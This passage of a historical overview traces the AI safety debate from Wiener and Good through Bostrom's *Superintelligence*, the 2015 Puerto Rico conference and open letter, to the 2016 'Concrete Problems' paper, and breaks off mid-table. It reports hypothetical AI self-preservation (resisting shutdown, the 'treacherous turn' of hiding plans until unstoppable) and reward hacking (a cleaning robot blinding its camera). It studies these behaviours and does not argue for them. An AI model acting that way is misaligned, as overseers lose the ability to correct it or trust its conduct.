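# How the present debate on AI safety began in the mid-2010s and widened with generative AI

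## What AI safety meant before 2014 and why machine learning made it topical

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It includes laboratory research, company policy, advocacy and law, and the harms range from a hiring program that scores women lower to the extinction of humanity. Before 2014, only a few philosophers, writers and donors publicly worried about extinction, and most computer scientists paid them little attention. By 2016, this concern had become a subject of machine-learning research. Systems that generate text and images later widened the debate to include copyright, jobs, schooling and emotional dependence, and drew in governments and much of the public.

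People use the phrase "AI safety" in two senses. The broad sense covers work against any harm from AI, while the narrow sense covers only work against catastrophe from advanced systems, usually ones that nobody has built yet. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask which sense the field uses. They start from a simple definition called the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. By that test, a study of biased algorithms counts as much as a study of how a future machine might escape human control. They think many researchers would probably accept this definition if asked, yet often speak and act as if it were false.

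Harding and Kirk-Giannini rely on what people in the field have published about it. A 2021 research agenda from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI emphasised "long-term and long-tail risks", where "long-tail" means roughly "catastrophic". The founders of an online forum for alignment researchers said their main reason for starting it was the danger that powerful AI may pose to civilisation. A 2022 overview uses "AI safety" interchangeably with "AGI safety", where AGI is artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system about as versatile as a person. Such quotations show that the narrow sense is common among prominent people, but not how common, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini did not count papers or poll researchers.

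On a third reading, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that lists the ways a system can fail, estimates how likely each failure is and designs against it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject this reading because it would exclude philosophical arguments about advanced machines and proposals for licensing laws, which people in the field plainly regard as part of their work. They recommend the broad sense because a field's boundaries affect who gets grants and whom politicians consult, so a narrow definition can leave some harms without an advocate. They argue that even the broad sense excludes some questions, such as who may legitimately hold power through AI, which is not mainly about reducing harm. They are proposing how people ought to use the term, and a shared name would not by itself give the two groups shared methods. Both senses are currently in use, so a reader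 has to check each time which one a speaker means.

The other terms that recur in the debate have more settled meanings.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand | Engineers feed a program a million labelled photographs until it can label new ones. |
| Reinforcement learning | Training a system by rewarding some results of its actions more than others | A game-playing program gets a reward whenever its score rises. |
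| Reward hacking | Getting a high score by a route that defeats the purpose of the score | The same program finds a bug that adds points and stops playing the game. |
| AI alignment | The problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend | A company wants correct answers for its customers, and training produces a system that flatters them. |
| Superintelligence | An AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual tasks | An unbeatable chess program does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. |
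| Existential risk | A risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects | A pandemic that could kill everyone is such a risk; a stock-market crash is not. |
| AI ethics | Research on fairness, accountability, transparency and other social effects of AI systems, mostly those already in use | A researcher tests whether a lending program turns down one ethnic group more often than another with the same finances. |
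| Generative AI | Models that produce text, images, sound or video | A user types "a fox in the snow" and gets a picture of one. |
| Large language model | A model trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and so able to write | The chatbot ChatGPT runs on one. |
| Staged release | Publishing a model in steps, smaller or more restricted versions first, to watch for harm | A developer publishes a small version in spring and the full one in autumn. |
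| Distraction argument | The claim that attention to existential risk draws concern and resources away from present harms | A critic complains that ministers discuss extinction while faulty software cuts off people's benefits. |
| Effective altruism | A movement that tries to find, by evidence and reasoning, how to do the most good with money and careers | A donor compares charities by lives saved per dollar before giving. |

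### Warnings before 2014

Few of the people who gave early warnings about advanced machines called the subject AI safety, a label researchers settled on only around 2015. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) began with programs that play checkers. Such a program reviewed its past games, changed the weight it gave to each feature of the board, and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours.

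Wiener reasoned that a machine that learns will find strategies its designer did not foresee. It also works faster than people can follow, so they may not realise that they should switch it off until it has finished. Its initial instructions therefore have to be right. A bottle factory told to maximise output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on a war game with the wrong rules for victory could win on points even if the country was lost. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". Half a century later, the difficulty of ensuring this became known as the alignment problem.

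The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, added the idea of runaway improvement. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom built a book-length argument partly on this idea in 2014. Good welcomed the prospect, and wrote in the paper's first sentence that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His warning was a proviso that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Gizmodo quotes the proviso, but many retellings omit it. The argument also has a gap, because better designers might not produce an explosion if each improvement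 is much harder to find than the last.

The first organisation to work on AI safety was MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. By its own account, it started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with the goal of speeding up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within three years its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had come to think that such a system would not automatically share human values, and the institute shifted most of its research to this problem. Yudkowsky's blog posts led to LessWrong, a community site where much of the later debate took place. After the institute changed its name in 2013, it concentrated on foundational mathematics, which had little to do with the programs most computer scientists were writing.

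In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scholarly society for AI, convened a panel of leading researchers that considered whether people could lose control of AI. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the members doubted there would be an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control, and that one group suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were. The members still wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems will do.

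Two of the panel's three groups dealt with nearer-term issues: privacy, programs that can explain their reasoning, criminal use of AI, liability for the mistakes of autonomous systems, and machines that appear to care for people while feeling nothing. Much of the broad agenda had therefore been written down by 2009. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the origins of the long-running project of that name to the panel.

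The chairs said their colleagues were calm because AI scientists openly found the pace of progress "somewhat disappointing". The panel met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genes. The biologists had been responding to a new and fast-moving technique, which AI researchers in 2009 did not think they had. Researchers were also less receptive to the warnings because these came from outside the field. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a talk in January 2015, Selman recalled that the warnings had seemed too alarmist and perhaps over-hyped.

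### The results that changed the audience

By the time of that talk, according to Selman, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. For decades researchers had written programs that plan and reason on the assumption that something else would "somehow" supply the facts about the surroundings, which machine vision and hearing could now do.

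People usually cite a result from 2012. ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs, and its organisers ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. A program could offer five labels for each picture and made an error only if none of them was right. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a University of Toronto team entered a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units whose connections change in strength during training. It cut the rate to 16.4%, according to the organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The runner-up, which used older methods, had a rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. (Many accounts give the Toronto team's rate as 15.3%, but that is for a version trained on extra pictures.) The winning rate fell to 11.7% in 2013 and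 6.7% in 2014, by which time almost every team used neural networks.

Earlier entrants had designed by hand the visual features their programs looked for. The Toronto network learned its own from 1.2 million labelled pictures, by adjusting some 60 million numbers. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall, in a preface to the 2017 reprint of their paper *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, that most vision researchers had thought this could never work, and that a leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks. Theirs is the winning side's account, but other evidence supports it. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that no network of this kind entered the competition in 2010 or 2011, and Selman's slides describe an advance that researchers had not predicted, in a method many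 of them had abandoned.

Training took five or six days on two graphics cards, and Krizhevsky and colleagues expected better results simply from waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets. If they were right, progress could continue without anyone first understanding how vision works.

Recognising a photograph is still a long way from acting in the world. The London company DeepMind took a step in that direction with Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who trained a neural network to play video games from the 1970s and 1980s. The network received the picture on the screen, the changes in score and a list of possible joystick moves, and nobody told it the rules. For each situation *s* and each move *a* it learned to estimate a number, Q(*s*, *a*): the total future reward to expect from making that move and playing as well as possible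 afterwards. Correct estimates have to agree with one another in the following way:

Q(*s*, *a*) = the average of [ *r* + γ × the largest Q(*s*′, *a*′) ]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next situation, *a*′ is any move available there, and γ is a factor, normally a little below 1, that makes later points count for less. During training, the program sampled random moments from its past play and adjusted the network to bring the left side of the equation slightly closer to the right. During play, it mostly chose the move with the highest number, but occasionally moved at random to discover new tactics.

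Using one design and one set of settings for all seven games, the program beat all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three. Google bought DeepMind two months later, for 500 million euros according to Robohub's *Artificial General Intelligence that plays Atari video games* (2014). By February 2015 an improved version played 49 games about as well overall as a professional games tester. The program's generality impressed people more than its scores did. The Conversation quoted Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, as saying, "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed". DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis was more modest and spoke of a "first baby step" towards general-purpose machines, as Jacobson reported for PBS. His modesty was reasonable, since it took years for programs to play a few of the games well. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026)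 dates success across 57 Atari games to 2020.

Readers of Wiener would have recognised the set-up, in which a machine was given a number to maximise and left to find its own way to do it. Mnih and colleagues mention in passing that earlier Atari programs had exploited design flaws in several of the games, which is close to reward hacking on a scale small enough to study.

Go was a harder case because a game on its board of 19 by 19 lines has far too many possible continuations for a computer to search through. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from records of their games, then improved by playing against itself. It combined what it had learned with a selective search of likely continuations. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, found that experts in AI and Go generally agreed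 this was a significant milestone; the president of the British Go Association saw a "large, sudden jump in strength". Brundage wrote this the day before AlphaGo began its match with Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world, which it won in March 2016 by four games to one. Many researchers had expected such a result to take another decade, and their error about the timing, more than the game itself, made them doubt their other forecasts.

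None of the three results came close to the machine Good had imagined. Each task had an exact measure of success and almost unlimited practice or a very large set of examples, and most human work has neither. In early 2015 Selman still listed common sense as unsolved. He cited a test sentence in which a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", and a program had to work out whether "it" meant the ball or the table. Language models now answer such questions routinely.

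It was also unclear how researchers should respond to faster progress. The biologists of 1975 could contain dangerous experiments in laboratories, but Selman saw no equivalent for AI. Researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but they were unlikely to ban the underlying techniques, since face recognition already existed and driverless cars need autonomous control. Selman thought it more promising to build safeguards into the systems, either as provable limits on their behaviour or as separate programs that monitor them while they run.

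## Superintelligence, the Puerto Rico conference and the open letter of 2015

In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what could happen if machines surpass people in general intelligence. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. The book gave worried readers and sceptics a specific argument to cite or attack. Six months later, Bostrom spoke at a conference in Puerto Rico in the same session as Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, with a founder of DeepMind on the panel.

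### Bostrom's argument

Oxford University Press, the publisher of *Superintelligence*, introduces the book by saying that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas, because people have cleverer brains, and that the fate of people could come to depend in the same way on cleverer machines. Bostrom's explanation of why such machines would do harm starts from the relation between intelligence and goals.

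*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), whose argument became chapter 7 of *Superintelligence*, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Intelligence in this sense determines how well a system pursues a goal, whatever the goal is. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. A brilliant machine might aim only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate more and more digits of pi.

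Bostrom argues that an intelligent machine might not realise that counting sand is pointless, because it could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty people use to recognise moral truths, if there are any. This argument works partly because he defines intelligence so narrowly, and it shows only that such a machine is possible, not how likely anyone is to build one. He thought a machine with a simple goal would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That was a reasonable guess about programs whose designers write down the goal as a formula, but it is less obviously right about models that learn from human writing.

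The second premise is that very different goals call for the same means. Even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay in working order because, as Russell (2017) puts it in *Provably Beneficial AI*, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Bostrom calls this "instrumental convergence" and lists five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A machine needs no greed or fear of death to pursue them, since each makes success more likely. It would then have a reason to stop people from switching it off and to use the resources they live on for its own goal.

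A modest goal may not stop a machine from gathering ever more resources. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips has made them and estimates the probability that it has succeeded at *p*. Checking them again would raise the probability to *p* + ε, where ε is a tiny amount. If the machine values only the probability of success, it will keep checking and keep gathering resources for more checks. Bostrom says this holds only if using the extra resources has no drawback by the machine's own standards. If its designers had given even a slight weight to saving effort, it would stop once ε fell below that weight. He also allows that a program might accept its own deletion if a copy will carry on with the goal, and that the drawbacks of expansion might outweigh the benefits for a machine with equally strong rivals.

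Bostrom's argument also needs a premise about power, because the danger would matter much less if people could simply overpower the machine. A reconstruction of the book on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) calls this premise the first-mover thesis, which holds that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage because it came first. The thesis relies heavily on Good's idea of runaway improvement, since a machine that improves itself quickly could get far ahead of everyone else. Muehlhauser and Bostrom wrote in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that people might be no more able to negotiate with such a machine than chimpanzees are with people. Many summaries overstate the argument's conclusion. Betz's map of the argument, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), states it as the claim that extinction is a plausible default outcome, rather than a prediction that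 it will happen.

Engineers normally correct a machine by testing it, watching it fail and repairing it. Bostrom's last step is to doubt that this would work with a system more capable than its makers, because such a system has a reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever its goal. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, he calls the moment when it stops behaving well the "treacherous turn". He imagines an AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable, and it conceals the idea until nobody can stop it. Until then, each improvement in the system would have made its engineers more confident.

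The example shows how a good test record could mislead people. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, since a safe system would behave well too. In 2014 no machine was capable enough to be used as evidence for or against it.

GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, examined Bostrom's argument while considering whether to fund work on the problem, and found several possible weaknesses. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) notes that the argument assumes the machine is an agent, a program that predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the one with the highest score. Developers might first build powerful tools that are not agents, and these could change the situation completely. A machine with a bad goal might also tamper with its own reward and do nothing else. Progress might be slow enough for people to react. Chess programs, for example, took decades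 to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. GiveWell still thought the danger plausible and the stakes large enough to justify preparing. It added that researchers had paid less attention to governments using advanced AI for military advantage or social control. Its adviser Dario Amodei, who later became head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that the military danger, including the disruption of nuclear deterrence, might be among the most serious and least studied.

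### The first critics and the replies

Much of the early criticism appeared in November 2014 on Edge, a website where scientists and writers debate. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that people who fear AI project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that being smart is different from wanting something. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) points out that Pinker's distinction agrees with Bostrom's first premise. His objection does not address the second, because a machine that calculates pi could have a reason to seize resources without any urge to dominate.

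The writer Kevin Kelly did attack the second premise, because he could not see what an AI would gain by making itself impossible to alter. MIRI replied, following Bostrom, that a machine is more likely to reach its goal if nobody changes that goal. The physicist Lee Smolin thought the whole worry was an extrapolation from ever-faster chips. In fact, Bostrom and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, expected human-level AI somewhat later than the most-cited AI scientists, whose median estimate in a survey was an even chance by 2050. MIRI existed to work on this problem, so it had an interest in winning the exchange, but it represented Bostrom's argument correctly on these points.

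The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whose essay *The Myth Of AI* had started the discussion (Lanier, 2014), argued instead that the harm comes from thinking of programs as beings at all. Translation software works because companies collect new examples every day from the work of millions of human translators, without paying them for it. Thinking of the software as an independent mind leads people to overlook the translators. This harm was already happening, and Bostrom's argument does not address it. But a program with a badly chosen goal could be dangerous whether or not anyone thinks of it as a being.

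Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, wrote that the fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", in an essay quoted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He compared expecting AI to pursue its own purposes to expecting a calculator to start its own calculations. He is right that intelligence and autonomy are distinct, and GiveWell made a similar point about tools. But Bostrom's machine pursues the purpose its designers gave it, as Wiener's bottle factory did, rather than one it chose, and designers often want a system that acts by itself because it is more useful. Etzioni also noted that programs of the time could not pass a science test for fourth-graders, which language models now do easily. His main fear was that alarm would lead people to restrict AI and so lose benefits that could save lives.

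The best-known objection came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, in an interview of February 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng explained that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be crowded and polluted in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody can do anything productive about it today. Ng was disputing the assumption that people can do useful work on the problem before they know what the machines will be like, which leaves the premises about goals untouched. As evidence he cited machine translation programs, which had been trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse, so he thought human-level AI would need significantly different ideas. He also spoke of software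 becoming evil or sentient, though Bostrom's argument requires neither.

Ng kept using the comparison. In March 2016 he told an audience that he did not object to committees on the subject but would not want to be on one, Fortune (2016) reported. He worried more about jobs, and by 2017 he was saying that hype about evil AI whitewashed job displacement, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). Etzioni made a similar complaint in 2016 and added autonomous weapons to the neglected problems, GeekWire reported. These were early forms of the distraction argument, made by people who were building AI.

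Stuart Russell, the textbook author, answered most of these critics. In the Edge discussion he compared a capable machine to a genie or King Midas's wish, where "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", as quoted by the Future of Humanity Institute. He said that nobody in the field was asking for regulation of basic research, and that researchers should aim for intelligence provably aligned with human values.

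On timing, Russell liked to recall, as he does in his essay for Edge, that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but it doesn't show that Ng was wrong, because Russell selected this one case and many confident dismissals turn out to be correct. Russell's argument doesn't depend on Ng being wrong, since he held that a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" was enough, according to CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). He replied to the Mars comparison that the field was behaving as if it were spending billions on moving humanity to Mars with no plan for what to breathe.

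That retort does not tell anyone what to work on today, which was Ng's practical point. Russell's own research was an attempt to do so. He proposed building robots that aim to satisfy human values, start out uncertain what these are, and learn about them from what people do. His slides include a theorem that such a robot has an interest in letting people switch it off. A small example shows why. Suppose a robot is considering an action whose value to its owner, *u*, is either +10 or −8, with equal probability. Acting at once is worth +1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot leaves the decision to an owner who knows *u*, she lets it go ahead in the good case and switches it off in the bad one, which is worth (10 + 0)/2 = 5. In general,

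the average of max(*u*, 0) ≥ the larger of [ the average of *u* ] and 0

so the robot never loses by leaving the switch alone. This bears directly on Bostrom's last step, because it suggests that resistance to correction comes from certainty about the goal and that designers might avoid it. But the result assumes an owner who knows what is good for her and acts on it, and the robot gains nothing from deferring once it is sure of *u*. Russell himself lists irrationality, inconsistency and weakness of will among the human traits that make the problem hard.

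Etzioni tried to settle the question of timing with a survey. In March 2016 the AAAI asked 193 of its fellows a single question, when they thought superintelligence would arrive, and 80 replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, about 67% expected it to arrive, but in more than 25 years. A quarter answered "never". Etzioni considered 25 years beyond the foreseeable future and concluded that few experts saw a threat to humanity.

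Russell had answered "more than 25 years", but he was worried all the same. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Russell (2016) objected that Etzioni had never asked about a threat, and that Bostrom had explicitly declined to claim that a breakthrough was near. In Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, which did cover outcomes, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This figure combines mildly bad outcomes with extinction, so it doesn't show how many feared extinction. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that claims about risk should rest on data.

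### Four days in San Juan

By the time Ng gave his interview, Bostrom's argument had already reached the people who ran AI laboratories. The Future of Life Institute, a new group led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, invited about 80 people to San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Skype founder Jaan Tallinn helped pay for the event. The institute called it "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" and later listed it as *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The organisers admitted no journalists and barred guests from passing on one another's remarks without permission, so the public record is mostly the programme, some slides and a group photograph.

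On Saturday morning four speakers introduced the four themes: Ryan Calo on law, Erik Brynjolfsson on economics, Richard Sutton on how and when human-level AI might come, and Russell on the long-term future. Each theme then had a three-hour session. On Saturday afternoon Andrew McAfee of MIT, James Manyika of McKinsey and Michael Osborne of Oxford spoke in the first, which was about jobs. On Sunday morning Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dileep George and Tom Mitchell discussed whether human-level AI would happen and how. In the programme, the organisers asked everyone to save questions about the machines' goals until four o'clock.

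The four o'clock session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and Selman spoke, and the panel included Shane Legg of DeepMind, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. The AAAI's panel had considered Good's idea of an intelligence explosion in 2009 and doubted it. Now Legg, a founder of the leading laboratory, was debating it with Yudkowsky, a persistent outsider to the field. Monday's session returned to law, including who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone, and Google's general counsel sat on the panel.

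About a quarter of the programme dealt with Bostrom's subject. None of the published session descriptions mentions discrimination by software already in use. The photograph also shows two younger guests who were not on the programme: Ilya Sutskever, one of the three researchers who built the 2012 ImageNet network, and Paul Christiano, a graduate student at Berkeley. Musk and Sutskever helped found OpenAI before the end of the year. The caption does not name Ng, Etzioni or Lanier, so the sharpest critics were probably absent.

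### What the signers of the letter agreed to

The organisers circulated a four-paragraph open letter among the guests and published it on 12 January. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, as the letter is titled, describes the progress of AI and the investment it attracts. It then recommends more research to ensure that increasingly capable systems are "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

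The letter is specific about benefits, including a possible end to disease and poverty, but its only word for the dangers is "pitfalls". The words "risk", "safety", "extinction" and "superintelligence" do not occur in it. People could therefore sign it whether they were worried about a machine escaping human control or a car braking too late. The letter also says that AI systems must do what "we" want without defining "we", and a surveillance system can do exactly what a dictator wants. The word "beneficial" excludes such a system, but the signers did not have to agree on who decides what is beneficial.

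This breadth was useful to Tegmark, who was looking for common ground between people who feared superintelligent AI and people who, like Etzioni, thought one-sided coverage was giving their field a bad name. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including Etzioni, who did so a month after his essay about calculators. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known researchers on neural networks, as well as Nvidia's chief executive Jen-Hsun Huang, all three founders of DeepMind, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

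His signature is good evidence that people could sign without accepting Bostrom's argument. GiveWell, whose staff had attended the conference, said it was unsure how far the signers meant to endorse research on loss of control. It reasoned that the problem deserved to be taken more seriously if they did, and that if they did not, their failure to engage with it was also a reason to worry. Since GiveWell reached the same conclusion either way, the signatures lend its argument little support. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed eminent researchers who worried about superintelligence, but questioned whether rival lists of names reflected a real controversy. The letter fits that reading, since both camps could agree on doing some research now.

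The longer document attached to the letter is more explicit. Its published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), begins with jobs, liability, privacy and autonomous weapons, and mentions that the inequality caused by automation may fall along lines of race, class and gender. It then divides the technical work into four topics and covers each twice, first for systems that already existed or soon would, and then for far more capable ones.

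| Topic | Question | Example from existing or near-term technology | The same topic for far more capable systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Researchers proved mathematically that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification, which strongly guards against crashes. | How can anyone prove that a program will stay within its limits after it has rewritten itself many times? |
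| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | A robot vacuum cleaner with the goal of picking up as much dirt as possible dumps its dirt and picks it up again. | How can a system learn what people value, when nobody can write it all down? |
| Security | How can designers stop outsiders from manipulating the system? | Sounder software would have fewer holes like Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read private data from web servers. | Can engineers build a secure "container" for a system that might itself cause harm outside? |
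| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" | A self-driving car needs a safe way to hand over to a human driver. | Can designers build a system that does not resist shutdown or changes to its goal? |

The vacuum cleaner example shows why proofs alone are not enough. Russell and colleagues give the general form of a proof about a system as "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Such a proof can be valid but useless, because φ is false in the real world or because ψ is the wrong requirement. The vacuum cleaner meets its requirement, but the designer should have asked for a clean floor. Nobody can prove that ψ is the right requirement, because there is no formal definition of "desirable" to check it against. The example restates Wiener's warning in a form that computer scientists could work on.

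Bostrom's last two steps also appear in the document's long-term section on control. Russell and colleagues write that a system which picks the best actions for a task would avoid anything that stops it from continuing, including shutdown, and they call a system without this tendency "corrigible". They also quote a Stanford project's question about superintelligences that could "threaten humanity". Signers who read only the letter would not have seen any of this. For those who doubted that such machines would come, they compare the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably not burn down. The comparison justifies a modest sum, which is all they ask for, but not any particular amount.

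### Musk's money and the institute's account of its effect

At the end of the conference, Musk announced a gift of $10 million to the institute for research grants. The institute's review of the year, *2015* (Conn, 2015), reports that nearly 300 applications arrived and that on 1 July the institute announced grants totalling $7 million to 37 teams, an average of about $190,000 each. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, also contributed, so GiveWell was not quite an outsider when it took a favourable view of the topic that August.

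The sum was small for the AI industry but large for this subject. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, so this single round of grants was more than three times their combined annual budgets. The money was also for work on subjects other than superintelligence. According to GiveWell, the call for proposals covered the four technical topics, employment, liability, privacy, weapons and summer schools for students. One recipient was Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, who had been on a panel in San Juan.

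Conn writes that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about AI safety before the conference, and that essentially everyone there had signed the letter by the end. She also cites a *Washington Post* article as saying that the "beneficial AI" movement went mainstream in 2015. The institute was describing its own success, so the claim should be treated with some caution. Its organisers chose the guests and wrote a letter that was easy to sign. By Selman's account, progress in machine vision and hearing had already changed many researchers' minds, and the conference may have given them a way to express a concern they already had. The grants are firmer evidence of a change because nearly 300 groups made the effort to apply, although researchers also apply for funding to study problems that do not worry them.

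## Concrete Problems in AI Safety, the 2016 paper that restated the worry as machine-learning research

Ng had objected that nobody could work productively on dangerous AI without knowing what the machines would be like. In June 2016 six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of problems they considered "ready for experimentation today" with existing programs. They treated harmful behaviour as a fault in the design of a machine-learning system and asked where in the design the fault arose. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's neural-network research group, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. Christiano had been a guest in San Juan, and the Future of Life Institute's new grants partly funded his work.

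Conn (2016) recorded Amodei's reasons that August in *Transcript*. Amodei, who had worked at Baidu before Google, had noticed that a speech recogniser could be almost as good as a person on clear American speech but terrible on an accent or a noisy recording. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking. But he thought researchers who wanted to know how machine learning goes wrong should, for now, stick to systems that people were building or would probably build within a few years.

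### Accidents and where they come from

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". The definition covers anything from a broken vase to an overloaded power grid. It excludes deliberate misuse and harm that the designer foresaw and accepted.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. A designer may give the system the wrong objective, which is the formula it tries to maximise. Or the designer can tell a good result from a bad one, but checking takes so much time or effort that the system must usually guess. Or the objective is right and the harm comes from something the system has not yet learned. The paper groups its five problems under these headings and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

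| Where the design goes wrong | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | Experiment that Amodei and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. | A program has to move a block past vases that nobody has told it to avoid, in a new arrangement each time. |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | It earns reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its vision. | A program learns in a simulated world where it could distort its own perception, and researchers check whether it still pursues the real goal. |
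| Objective too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | It should throw out a stray sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it cannot ask about every object. | A program sees its reward in only a tenth of its attempts and has to learn almost as fast as if it saw all of them. |
| Incomplete learning | Safe exploration | It tries out ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket. | A program explores small simulated worlds with many kinds of disaster, all of which a careful learner could predict. |
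| Incomplete learning | Distributional shift, a difference between the training data and the situations met in use | It learned its job in a factory and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office. | A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings has to indicate when it is unsure about noisy or accented ones. |

Researchers had already written a good deal about exploration and distributional shift, and the paper mostly reviews that work. Side effects were less familiar and are difficult to prevent. A robot could be penalised for breaking a vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. A general penalty for any change to the room would give the robot a reason to stop people from moving their chairs. Amodei and colleagues consider comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box.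 They also consider penalising the robot for having influence, but the best-known measure of influence counts how many different outcomes an agent can choose between, so a button that cuts the power to a million houses scores no higher than a light switch. They offer all of these as preliminary ideas.

### Reward hacking in numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the robot would cover its own camera. Suppose it works for 100 steps and earns 1 point for every step in which the camera shows no mess. Cleaning the office takes 20 steps, and covering the camera takes one.

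| Strategy | Steps used | Points earned | Office at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the office | 20 | 100 − 20 = 80 | Clean |
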